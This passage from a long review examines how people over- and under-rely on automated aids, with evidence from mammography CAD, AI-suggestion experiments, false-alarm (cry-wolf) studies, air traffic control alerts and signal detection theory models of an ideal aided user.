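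But trust alone doesn't easily explain the direction of the effect. If people rely on a machine because they trust it, they should rely less on a worse one, and its failure to prompt should do less harm. Perhaps the radiologists, like the readers who filled in the questionnaires in the UK, did not notice how poor the prompts were. Or perhaps the extra false marks took up time and attention that they would otherwise have spent on the unmarked areas. This would cause errors of omission even if the radiologists did not defer to the machine at all.

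### Less searching, reassurance and diagnosis by prompt

Skitka's team explained errors of omission as a loss of vigilance, in which people watch less closely when an aid is also checking for problems. On this account, a mammogram reader who sees no marks from the aid stops searching early and never looks properly at a cancer it missed.

Alberdi and colleagues think that a missing prompt may also change how readers interpret what they see, particularly doubtful features. A reader notices an ambiguous shadow, sees that the software has not marked it, and decides that it is probably harmless. If the shadow is a cancer, the reader has searched adequately and seen it but misjudged it. Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and their colleagues watched readers work with this software, and some used a missing prompt as a reason not to recall a patient, although the device's label specifically warned against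 doing so.

Prompts can also change the interpretation in the other direction. The designers meant a mark as an instruction to look, but a reader who has already seen the feature learns only that the software also found it suspicious. It is natural to treat the mark as a second opinion, and the increased suspicion in the 2008 reanalysis suggests that many readers did.

The evidence does not show how much less searching and false reassurance each contribute. In the 2008 reanalysis, readers were less likely to detect unmarked cancers and less likely to consider them malignant, so both may have played a part. But a reader's report can't show whether the reader overlooked a feature or saw it and thought it too trivial to mention. Recording eye movements would help distinguish the two.

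Neville Moray's complaint about the word "complacency" is strongest for mammogram reading. The word has some justification in Skitka's simulator, where perfectly reliable instruments were in plain view, but a mammogram reader has only the films and the prompts. The manufacturer deliberately set the software to miss few cancers, even though it would then make many false marks. A reader who uses it for months will therefore learn that an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal. This is true, and even an ideal reader would give it some weight, but the reader will also apply it to the occasional mammogram where the software misses a cancer.

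For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that experience with a tool will stop users from relying on it too much. Users will see it make some mistakes but get far more cases right. They will notice its mistakes most easily on cases that they find easy themselves, where they need the least help. Readers also may not be able to follow an instruction to ignore the absence of a prompt, since much of their skill is quick pattern recognition that they can't fully describe. If a missing prompt makes a shadow look less suspicious, the reader may not realize that the prompt's absence affected their judgment.

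### Would it happen in ordinary screening?

Half of the women in the 2004 test set had cancer, and the software missed two thirds of the cancers, a mix not found in any screening programme. Alberdi's team acknowledged this and cited earlier findings that radiologists' judgements shift with the frequency of disease, and that mammogram readers' accuracy in tests correlates poorly with their accuracy in the clinic. Both groups of readers saw the same cases, so the unusual mix can't explain why one group recalled more cancers than the other, but it could have made the difference larger or smaller than it would be in practice.

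The mix also affects how much the errors matter overall. Suppose a tool lowers its users' sensitivity by 21 percentage points on the cancers it fails to mark. If it marks 90% of cancers, the loss applies to only a tenth of them, so overall sensitivity falls by 2.1 points. A gain of 2.3 points on the marked cancers would offset that. If the tool marks only a third of cancers, as in the test set, the overall loss is 14 points, and the gain on the marked cancers would have to be 42 points. The researchers chose their test set to reveal errors of omission, which it did, but it was also bound to make the net effect of CAD look bad.

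Evidence on false prompts comes from ordinary practice. A team led by Joshua Fenton examined four years of decisions with and without CAD at 43 US centres, covering more than 200,000 women. According to Alberdi and colleagues' summary of the 2007 study, recalls and biopsies increased significantly with CAD, without a matching rise in the number of cancers found. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the readings with and without CAD may have contributed. Still, it is hard to see why needless recalls would increase if radiologists were ignoring the marks. In the 2004 pair and in Taplin's study, however, readers recalled *fewer* healthy women with CAD. Deference can explain both results, since false marks encourage recalls and the absence of marks discourages them. But it cannot predict which result will occur unless one knows how many healthy women the software has marked.

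### Experiments with AI suggestions

The mammography software in these studies is now more than 20 years old. Recent experiments use newer systems, or suggestions that people believe come from AI. In most of them, the machine gives an answer that the person accepts or changes, which is slightly different from a prompt. These experiments can reveal errors of commission, but not how people are affected when the machine gives no prompt.

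In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest of these studies, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen stated a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written these figures themselves to control the errors. They scored each person on seven tables, and the figure attributed to the AI was wrong for four of them.

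Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others only had to say that it was wrong. Those who had to supply the figure accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also made fewer needless changes to correct ones, and their accuracy did not fall (it was 68%, against 66% for the others). The extra work made people less willing to object. This looks like deference, but it could happen without people trusting the AI more, because agreeing with it took less work.

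Trust did seem to matter in another part of the experiment. A week before the task, some workers completed a survey of their attitudes to AI. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But the sceptics had an advantage in this task, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. They also tended to change more suggestions that were right. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they could have lost more accuracy by changing right suggestions than they gained by catching wrong ones.

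The AI's first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. Fresh judgments would count against the view that people defer to the machine.

Whether workers caught an error also depended on how hard it was to recognise. They corrected 82% of the misspelt figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many workers probably did not know the rules well enough to find the right answer on their own, so the remaining 69% should not all be attributed to deference. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of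 the errors the AI caused.

There is also a more general objection to evidence from online workers, who are paid by the task and may have little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the negative studies had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Where studies with experts and realistic tasks did find automation bias, the evidence was much weaker. Thirteen studies are not many, but the pattern suggests that experiments with uninterested participants exaggerate how much professionals defer. (Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus for being among the most accurate, and it made no difference, but the bonus was only 75 pence.)

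Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, on a task from their own profession. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they did it again with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold.

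The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used the AI. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI ended up, like the AI, on the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 others, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer. A ten-second countdown did not make the harmful changes more frequent, although the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review by Goddard's team found similar rates of harmful changes, from 6% to 11%, in other medical specialties.

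The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must therefore be higher among estimates where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. However, experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 estimates.

A statistical model of the estimates shows that the experts deferred partially, with their final answers giving a weight of about 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, which is close to averaging the two. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40%, and the true figure is 20%. If the expert moves halfway, to 30%, the answer crosses the 25% threshold and counts as automation bias. Yet averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and it probably helped make these experts more accurate overall. More worryingly, they still moved towards the AI's estimate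 when it was worse than their own, although they moved less. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less.

Some of the 38 harmful changes may have been unrelated to the AI. These estimates vary a good deal between occasions, so an expert whose first answer was just below the threshold could give one above it two weeks later without any advice. The unaided session always came first, and there was no second unaided session to show how often this happens.

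## The view that false alarms teach people to ignore alerts

Halligan's radiologists each dismissed roughly 15 of the 20 correct prompts that could have helped them. Deference can explain why a pathologist drifts towards a wrong estimate, or why a mammogram reader passes over an unmarked shadow, but it doesn't explain these dismissals. The usual explanation is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which each false alarm lowers the user's trust in the next alert, so the user answers true alerts late or not at all. The radiologists saw more than 13 false prompts per patient, which gave them plenty of opportunity to learn to distrust the prompts.

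This view combines two claims. The first is that users come to believe, often correctly, that most alerts are false. The second is that this belief makes them miss true alerts they would otherwise have recognised. Evidence for the first claim is easy to find, and people often present it as evidence for the second.

### Operators who stop answering

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, for the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore alerts. In 1988, Robert Sorkin, who studied how people detect signals, drew attention to the more drastic reaction of switching alarms off, in a two-page article, "Why are people turning off our alarms?" Operators who do this will also miss the true alerts.

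Sorkin and David Woods had already argued in 1985 that designers should not tune a detector as though it worked alone. As Alberdi and colleagues summarise the argument, the setting that works best for the detector alone may not work best for the detector and person together. A designer who accepts more false alarms to catch every target may gain nothing if the operator then ignores the alarms.

On this view, false alarms lead people to ignore alerts by reducing their trust in them. Alberdi and colleagues describe experiments in which people trusted and used a tool much less once they noticed its errors. People who learned why the tool made errors were more likely to keep trusting it. However, early errors made no such difference to Beck's online workers.

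Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) made the best-known measurements in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, appears to cover the same experiment. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the task also changed response rates there, but only modestly.

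Probability matching costs a lot of true alarms. Suppose that a quarter of the alarms are true and that the person can't tell which. Someone who answers a random quarter of them ignores 75% of the true alarms, and most of the alarms that he or she does answer are false. The decision is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who ignores every alarm. (Ignoring them all could still be a terrible policy if a missed true alarm costs far more than a needless response.)

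### What happens when people can check

This view depends largely on people being unable to tell which alarms are false. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments, with 256 participants in all, to test whether people still ignore unreliable alarms when they can check them.

The participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an automatic inspector showed a red or green light for each container of product. They decided whether to send each container back for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic. The inspector caught 80% of the bad containers but also flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and changed only how many containers were bad, which varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%.

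The 56 students in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms when one in ten was true, and nearly all when at least seven in ten were. Strategies varied widely among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less. Sixteen ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

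In the second experiment, 80 other students could open an image that showed for certain whether the container was bad. Checking took about eight seconds, and they could not do the arithmetic during that time. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, the students checked most of them, and nobody in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored 90% or more of the alarms.

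Students with the least reliable alarms judged them most accurately. They were right about 98% of their alarms when one in ten was true, compared with 87% when nine in ten were. Students with reliable alarms did worse because they often accepted them without checking. But students in the three groups whose alarms were true at most half the time did less work on the other task, completing about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with about 75 for the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

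Making the check slower changed little. In the third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth experiment, extra work from another task did affect the result, and Manzey and colleagues cite earlier research by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

These results cast doubt on the simple version of the cry-wolf account for any job in which people can examine what the machine has marked. But in the chemical plant, checking always gave the right answer. A baggage screener can have a suspicious bag opened, whereas a radiologist who examines a marked fold only sees the same ambiguous image again. Experiments that vary the number of false marks on bowel scans test more directly whether distrust makes radiologists dismiss true prompts.

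The sessions were also short, and the researchers told the students exactly how reliable their alarms were. Someone who has heard the same false alarm for years may well behave differently.

### Compliance and reliance

So far "trust" has covered two different tendencies. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use *compliance* for the tendency to act on an alert and *reliance* for the tendency not to act when there is no alert. The distinction comes from work Joachim Meyer published in 2001 and 2004.

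Compliance and reliance can differ for the same device. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has good reason to doubt the alarm and equally good reason to trust its silence. In general, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance but not reliance, while misses should do the reverse.

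Low compliance leads people to dismiss true prompts, and high reliance leads to errors of omission. If Meyer's distinction holds, a mammogram reader could dismiss correct marks and also miss unmarked cancers while using the same software. This reader would both distrust the software and rely on it.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the prediction with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range.

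After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no aid. In the other three, a synthesised voice announced failures, perfectly for one group, with many false alarms for another, and with many misses for the third. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether their answer was right.

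| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | none | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures without an alert | 40 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Share of true alerts accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Share of false alerts accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
| Response time to failures with an alert | 0.91 s (no alert given) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

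Half of the prediction held up well. Misses did not affect compliance, since students whose aid often missed failures still responded at once when it gave an alert. False alarms reduced compliance. Students who had heard many of them took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students who had heard many false alarms were double-checking the gauge.

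Yet they accepted 93% of the true alerts, only three percentage points fewer than students whose aid never made a mistake. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was mostly a delay of a little over a second, which might be serious in a cockpit but would hardly matter to someone reading a scan.

The students also accepted 35% of the false alerts, although they knew such alerts were common and had the gauge in front of them. Dixon and colleagues treat this figure as a sign of low compliance because the students rejected the other 65%, but it also looks like a high rate of errors of commission. Some students may have checked the gauge and misread it, and those errors would have more to do with poor evidence than with trust or distrust.

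Misses made people vigilant. Students who knew their aid missed most failures caught 95% of the failures it missed. The mammogram readers in Alberdi's 2004 experiment, who had not been warned that the software performed poorly, caught far fewer of the unmarked cancers. The mammograms were much harder to interpret, so the warning can't explain all of the difference, but using an aid that misses things clearly doesn't always lead to errors of omission.

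### Where the prediction failed

The other half of the prediction was that false alarms would not affect reliance. In the false-alarm group, the aid never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge until they heard an alert. Dixon and colleagues measured how well these students controlled the drifting target before any alert or failure in each trial. If they were relying on the aid's silence, they should have done as well as the group with the perfect aid.

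They did much worse. The average tracking error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the group whose aid missed failures, compared with 98 in the group with no aid and 131 in the group with a perfect aid. The difference between the two groups with faulty aids was not statistically significant, but the difference between the false-alarm and perfect-aid groups was. Students who had no need to watch the gauge apparently watched it anyway.

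Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- The false-alarm group heard many more alerts, and the sounds themselves may have been disruptive.
- People notice a false alarm more easily than a miss, so false alarms may persuade them that the aid is bad in general.
- Students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert faster.

The noise explanation is awkward because tracking was measured only before the alert in each trial, so any disruption would have had to carry over from earlier trials. Dixon and colleagues doubt that these students were checking the gauge before the alert, since they responded more slowly than the others. But the students had a strong reason to check, because the aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, and anyone who expects an alert nine times in ten might sensibly watch the gauge. In that case, they were watching because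 the aid was rarely silent, not because they had stopped trusting its silence.

Manzey and colleagues did not find the same spillover. In their first experiment, when green lights were seldom wrong, students took no action on them, whether 10% or 50% of the red lights were true. When checking was possible, a small rise in misses had a large effect, and students checked green lights noticeably more often when 93% of them were correct than when 98% were. But Manzey and colleagues also list several studies in which false alarms did reduce reliance, including the one by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler.

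The evidence supports a distinction between compliance and reliance, but it doesn't show that the two are fully independent. Dixon's groups had only seven or eight students each after one exclusion, and the researchers say their result can't rule out a single underlying process.

### Ignored alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control has had problems with false alarms for decades, and its records are unusually good. Radar data show what the aircraft did, and voice recordings show what the controller told the pilots. Software gives the controller a *conflict alert* when it predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close. Another alert warns that an aircraft may descend below the minimum safe altitude for the area.

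Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. The alerts and warnings came from five centres that handle aircraft en route and 17 facilities that handle traffic nearer to airports.

| Alerts with no response from the controller | En route | Near airports |
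|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
| Altitude warnings | 91% | 61% |

These figures alone make the cry-wolf effect look more severe than the other data suggest. None of the ignored alerts led to an operational error or deviation, the FAA's terms for breaches of its safety rules. About a third of the conflict alerts ended so quickly that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had resolved itself. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

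Many of these alerts were therefore correct under the software's rule but not useful, because the controller already knew about the aircraft and had a plan for them. Allendoerfer and colleagues call these "nuisance alerts" and estimate that they made up 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts and 87% to 97% of the altitude warnings. A count of dismissed true prompts would be misleading here unless it excluded alerts about aircraft that the controller had already handled.

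*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), a conference paper by the same researchers, shows how easy it is to treat the two ideas as one. The 2007 report used four percentages (62, 91, 44 and 61) to describe what controllers did, but the paper's summary gives them as estimates of how many alerts were unnecessary. Inferring this from controllers' behavior is plausible for this sample because no errors followed, but it would make it impossible to discover that controllers had ignored a necessary alert.

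A better test separates true alerts from false ones before looking at the controller's response. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, did this for 495 conflict alerts, using recorded aircraft tracks. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as the cry-wolf account predicts. But the researchers found no evidence that the extra ignored alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly.

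A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different figures of 497 alerts, 47% of them false. It adds that aircraft came closer than the required distance no more often at the facilities with more false alerts. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves.

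This is the strongest evidence against the cry-wolf account in ordinary work, but it covers only five facilities, and the lowest false-alert rate among them was 28%. If that rate is already enough to make controllers less responsive, they might be equally slow at all five, and comparing the facilities would not reveal the effect.

Wickens and colleagues found an exception when the conflict between two flight paths was hard to visualise. In these cases, controllers depended more on the alerting system but complied with it less. A controller who can't picture the collision has little besides the alert to go on, and may also find the alert harder to believe. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert software substantially, except perhaps to deal with these cases.

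### Why an override rate says so little

Hospital software that warns doctors about drug combinations raises the same problem of interpretation. A doctor who *overrides* an alert, by prescribing the drug anyway, may have ignored a real danger or may know that this patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

Doctors can override most alerts without dismissing any correct ones. Suppose that a hospital's software gives 1,000 alerts, of which 60 warrant a change of prescription. If doctors act on those 60 and 40 others, they override 900 alerts, a rate of 90%, but dismiss no correct ones.

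Now suppose the doctors act on only ten of the important alerts and on 90 of the others. The override rate is still 90%, but they have dismissed 50 of the 60 important alerts, or 83%. Even so, a panel of reviewers would judge only 50 of the 900 overrides inappropriate, or fewer than 6%.

The share of overrides that were inappropriate is therefore more informative than the override rate, but it doesn't measure how often doctors ignore correct alerts either, because its denominator is the overrides, most of which concern harmless combinations. To measure that, reviewers would also have to judge the alerts that doctors accepted.

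### The alerts that mattered

Some ignored alerts have preceded disasters. The FAA commissioned the 2007 report after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. The controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly responded to the alerts. In July 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cited 11 of its investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which it had concluded that controllers either did not notice an alert or did not take appropriate action.

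In a New York Times report quoted on the food-safety site barfblog, Mark Rosekind, a psychologist and NTSB member, said, "The volume of alarms desensitizes people. They learn to ignore them." The report described operators on an oil rig and in the control tower on Guam who were annoyed by false alarms that sometimes went off in the middle of the night.

These accidents show that people miss true alerts and that the harm can be severe. They are weaker evidence that earlier false alarms were the reason. Investigators start from accidents, so they don't see the true alerts that controllers answered in time. And a controller may not have heard an alert because it was too quiet or because they were too busy, rather than because they had learned to ignore it.

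The remedies for those causes can conflict. In February 2006, some controllers complained that the audible alarms on one radar system were needlessly loud even at the lowest volume, and they wanted a quieter setting. Controllers elsewhere were missing alerts, and the NTSB wanted alerts that would capture attention more reliably.

The FAA's sample, in which no ignored alert led to an error, is also consistent with the accident reports. The sample's percentages imply that controllers did not respond to between about 375 and 540 of the 785 alerts. Even with no errors in 540 ignored alerts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 180, because a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about three divided by the number of cases. A national system produces alerts all day, so a much lower rate would still cause accidents.

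As true alerts become rarer, it gets harder to find out whether people still respond to them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined the 315 conflict alerts that a system for West African upper airspace gave over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false. Whether the controllers responded perfectly to both true alerts or missed both, the result would reveal little about how they would respond to the next one.

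## The view that both errors follow from weak evidence and rare targets

Someone who neither defers to the machine nor distrusts it can still make the same errors. A radiologist who can't tell whether a bump the machine has marked is a polyp or a fold still has to decide whether to report it. If nearly all such bumps are folds, leaving it out is usually right, but some of the bumps left out will be polyps. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, lets us calculate how many such errors a careful and unbiased user would make.

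### Two overlapping curves

The theory reduces everything a user notices about a place, such as its shape and brightness, to one number, the strength of the evidence for a target. Both groups vary, so a few harmless places look very suspicious and a few targets look harmless. If we plot the two groups as bell curves, the targets' curve lies further to the right, but the curves overlap. In the overlap, the user can't tell which group a place belongs to, however carefully they look.

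The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the *discriminability*, or d′ ("d prime"). At a d′ of 0 the user can only guess, and at 5 the user almost never errs. With a d′ of 1.5, a user shown a target and a harmless place side by side would pick the target about 86% of the time.

The user also needs a *decision criterion*, the strength of evidence above which the user reports a target. With a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion halfway between the peaks, the user reports 77% of the targets and 23% of the harmless places. If the criterion moves one standard deviation to the right, the user reports only 4% of the harmless places but finds 40% of the targets. Moving the criterion reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the user needs better evidence, which means a larger d′.

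Researchers can work backwards from a person's error rates to both quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations, and c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the peaks. The value of c is positive for people who are strict and negative for people who report targets readily. The two formulas separate how well people recognise targets from how willing they are to report them.

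### One criterion after a prompt, another after silence

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this theory to a person who works with an automatic alarm. They treated the person and the machine as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide, each with its own criterion. In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin described how the person might combine the two channels. In their *contingent criterion* model, the person still judges each case, but uses a stricter criterion after silence than after a prompt. According to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, this became the usual account of how people use machines with yes-or-no outputs.

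The best place for each criterion depends on the costs of the two errors. A sensible user acts whenever

probability of a target × cost of a miss > probability of no target × cost of a false alarm

These probabilities have to reflect both the machine's output and the user's own evidence. The user's evidence enters as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a target produces evidence of that strength than a harmless place does. If the machine and the user err independently once we know the truth, Bayes' rule says that we can multiply the odds of a target, given the machine's output, by this ratio. Rearranging the inequality then gives the ideal criterion:

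likelihood ratio demanded = (odds against a target, given the machine's output) ÷ (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

*Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), gives the same rule for equal costs. It also places the ideal criterion on the evidence scale, at ln(required likelihood ratio) ÷ d′ from the midpoint.

### An ideal user who makes every error

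The invented detector from earlier marks 90% of targets and 10% of harmless cases, and 1% of all cases are targets. In this example, its user has a d′ of 1.5, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

1. Among its 10,000 cases, the odds against a target are 990 to 90, or 11 to 1, after a prompt. After silence, they are 8,910 to 10, or 891 to 1.
2. Because the costs are equal, the user demands likelihood ratios of 11 after a prompt and 891 after silence.
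3. The natural logarithm of 11 is 2.40, and dividing by 1.5 puts the criterion after a prompt 1.60 standard deviations to the right of the midpoint. The same calculation puts the criterion after silence at 4.53.
4. The peak for targets lies 0.75 to the right of the midpoint, so after a prompt the evidence has to be 0.85 standard deviations stronger than a typical target provides. About 20% of targets reach that level, and about 0.9% of harmless cases do.
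5. After silence, the evidence has to be 3.78 standard deviations stronger than a typical target provides. Fewer than one target in 10,000 reaches that level.

This user weighs the evidence perfectly and still dismisses four out of five true prompts. But for cancer, it would be absurd to treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the user divides both likelihood ratios by 20, and the criteria move to −0.40 after a prompt and 2.53 when there is no prompt.

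| | Equal costs | A miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio demanded after a prompt | 11 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood ratio demanded after silence | 891 | 44.6 |
| True prompts accepted | 20% | 87% |
| False prompts accepted | 0.9% | 36% |
| Unprompted targets found | under 0.01% | 4% |

With the higher penalty for a miss, the ideal user dismisses 11 of the 90 true prompts, accepts 359 of the 990 false ones, and misses all or nearly all of the 10 unprompted targets. This user makes all three errors without any bias towards or against the machine.

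The prompts are still well worth having. Without them, the same user would face odds of 99 to 1 against a target in every case and would find 38 of the 100 targets, with 343 false alarms. The prompts raise the number of targets found to 79 and the number of false alarms to 364.

But on the 10 targets that the detector fails to mark, the user's chance of finding each one falls from 38% to 4%. This weakens the case for the deference view, because an ideal user would also do worse on unprompted cancers with CAD, as mammogram readers did. These misses are errors of omission, yet the user would do worse overall by trying to avoid them.

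Accepted false prompts have the same problem. Of the harmless cases that the detector marks, the user would report 3.5% without the prompts and 36% with them. The odds of a report rise sixteenfold, compared with twelvefold for true prompts. So if we measure the effect as a change in odds, readers may simply be using the prompts as evidence even when false prompts raise their suspicion more than true ones, as in the 2008 mammography reanalysis.

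Small changes in prevalence also affect how often the ideal user accepts prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America have cancer. If prevalence in the example falls from 1% to 0.35%, the ideal user accepts only 67% of true prompts and 15% of false ones. A researcher who saw the same person use the same detector in both settings might conclude that the person had come to distrust it.

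### Tuning the machine for the pair

The model also explains why Sorkin and Woods advised against tuning a detector as though it worked alone. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector in the example does best alone with a threshold that marks 74% of targets and 2.8% of harmless cases. A looser threshold, which marks 81% and 4.6%, increases the total harm from its errors by about 6%. But when the ideal user checks the detector's output, the looser threshold leads to about 1% less total harm than the stricter one, because the user can reject many of the extra false prompts.

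The gain is tiny because this user adjusts perfectly to either setting. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from settings that account for the operator's workload, since a busy operator can't examine every alarm. They found that the pair's performance was highly sensitive to how well the machine's threshold matched the operator's strategy.

The example overstates how well the software and its user perform together, because it assumes that they err independently. A fold that the software marks by mistake probably looks more like a polyp than most folds do, so the user's d′ will be lower for marked places than for the scan as a whole. Targets that the software misses may also be harder for people to detect. Alberdi and colleagues argue that average error rates can therefore mislead, and that it matters more how often the software and the unaided reader fail on the same cases.

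### How far real users fall short

Bartlett and McCarley compared people with the ideal user and with several simpler strategies. In three experiments, 113 adults at Flinders University in Australia judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. In some blocks, an aid displayed its answer before each image appeared, and the researchers had told participants it was right 93% of the time.

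The participants were right about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% with it, but they would have done better by copying the aid every time.

The table compares each strategy's predicted d′ with the participants' actual d′ when they had the aid, across all three experiments. A positive figure means the strategy would have done better than the participants.

| Strategy | Predicted minus actual d′ |
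|---|---|
| Average one's own evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the better source | +1.00 |
| Average the two with equal weight | +0.92 |
| Use the ideal criterion for each of the aid's verdicts | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid thinks so | +0.46 |
| Always leave the decision to whichever is more accurate | +0.29 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid a random 93% of the time | +0.11 |
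| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

Following the aid 93% of the time came closest. This strategy resembles the probability matching that Bliss found in people who could not check their alarms, but the participants probably did not use it, because they would have agreed with the aid much more often than they did.

A version of Robinson and Sorkin's model with imperfect criteria fitted better. The participants moved their criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. Their average criterion was −0.54 when the aid answered "orange" (the ideal was −1.19) and 0.60 when it answered "blue" (the ideal was 1.19). By the formula above, they were using the aid as though it were right 75% to 80% of the time.

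With these cautious shifts, someone with a d′ of 2, roughly the participants' average, would reject about 6% of the aid's correct verdicts instead of the ideal 1%. They would also accept only about a third of its wrong verdicts, while an ideal user would accept more than half. So the participants made *fewer* errors of commission than an ideal user would have. Trying to catch the aid's mistakes made them less accurate, because the aid was usually right and their own evidence was worse.

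Another model fitted just as well. In it, people who disagree with the aid either follow it completely or ignore it, with a fixed probability that differs from person to person. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the contingent criterion because the other model fits best when these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as though people had no common tendency. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which model is right. A better test would vary how clear the images are, since people with a contingent criterion should overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong.

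Neither showing participants the strength of the aid's evidence nor scoring their answers made a reliable difference to their performance. In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number for this strength along with its verdict, but participants did no better than those who saw only the verdict. In one, participants won five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

Later experiments found similar under-use. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest, which is when relying on the aid would have helped most. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similar inefficiency when people compared faces with an aid's help.

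In Bartlett and McCarley's task, both answers were equally common, the aid was more accurate than the person, and participants learned after every image whether they had been right. None of these conditions holds for a radiologist using bowel CAD. The experiments show that people adjust too little in response to a machine's judgment, but they don't show whether people still do so when almost every prompt is false.

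### Why people miss rare targets

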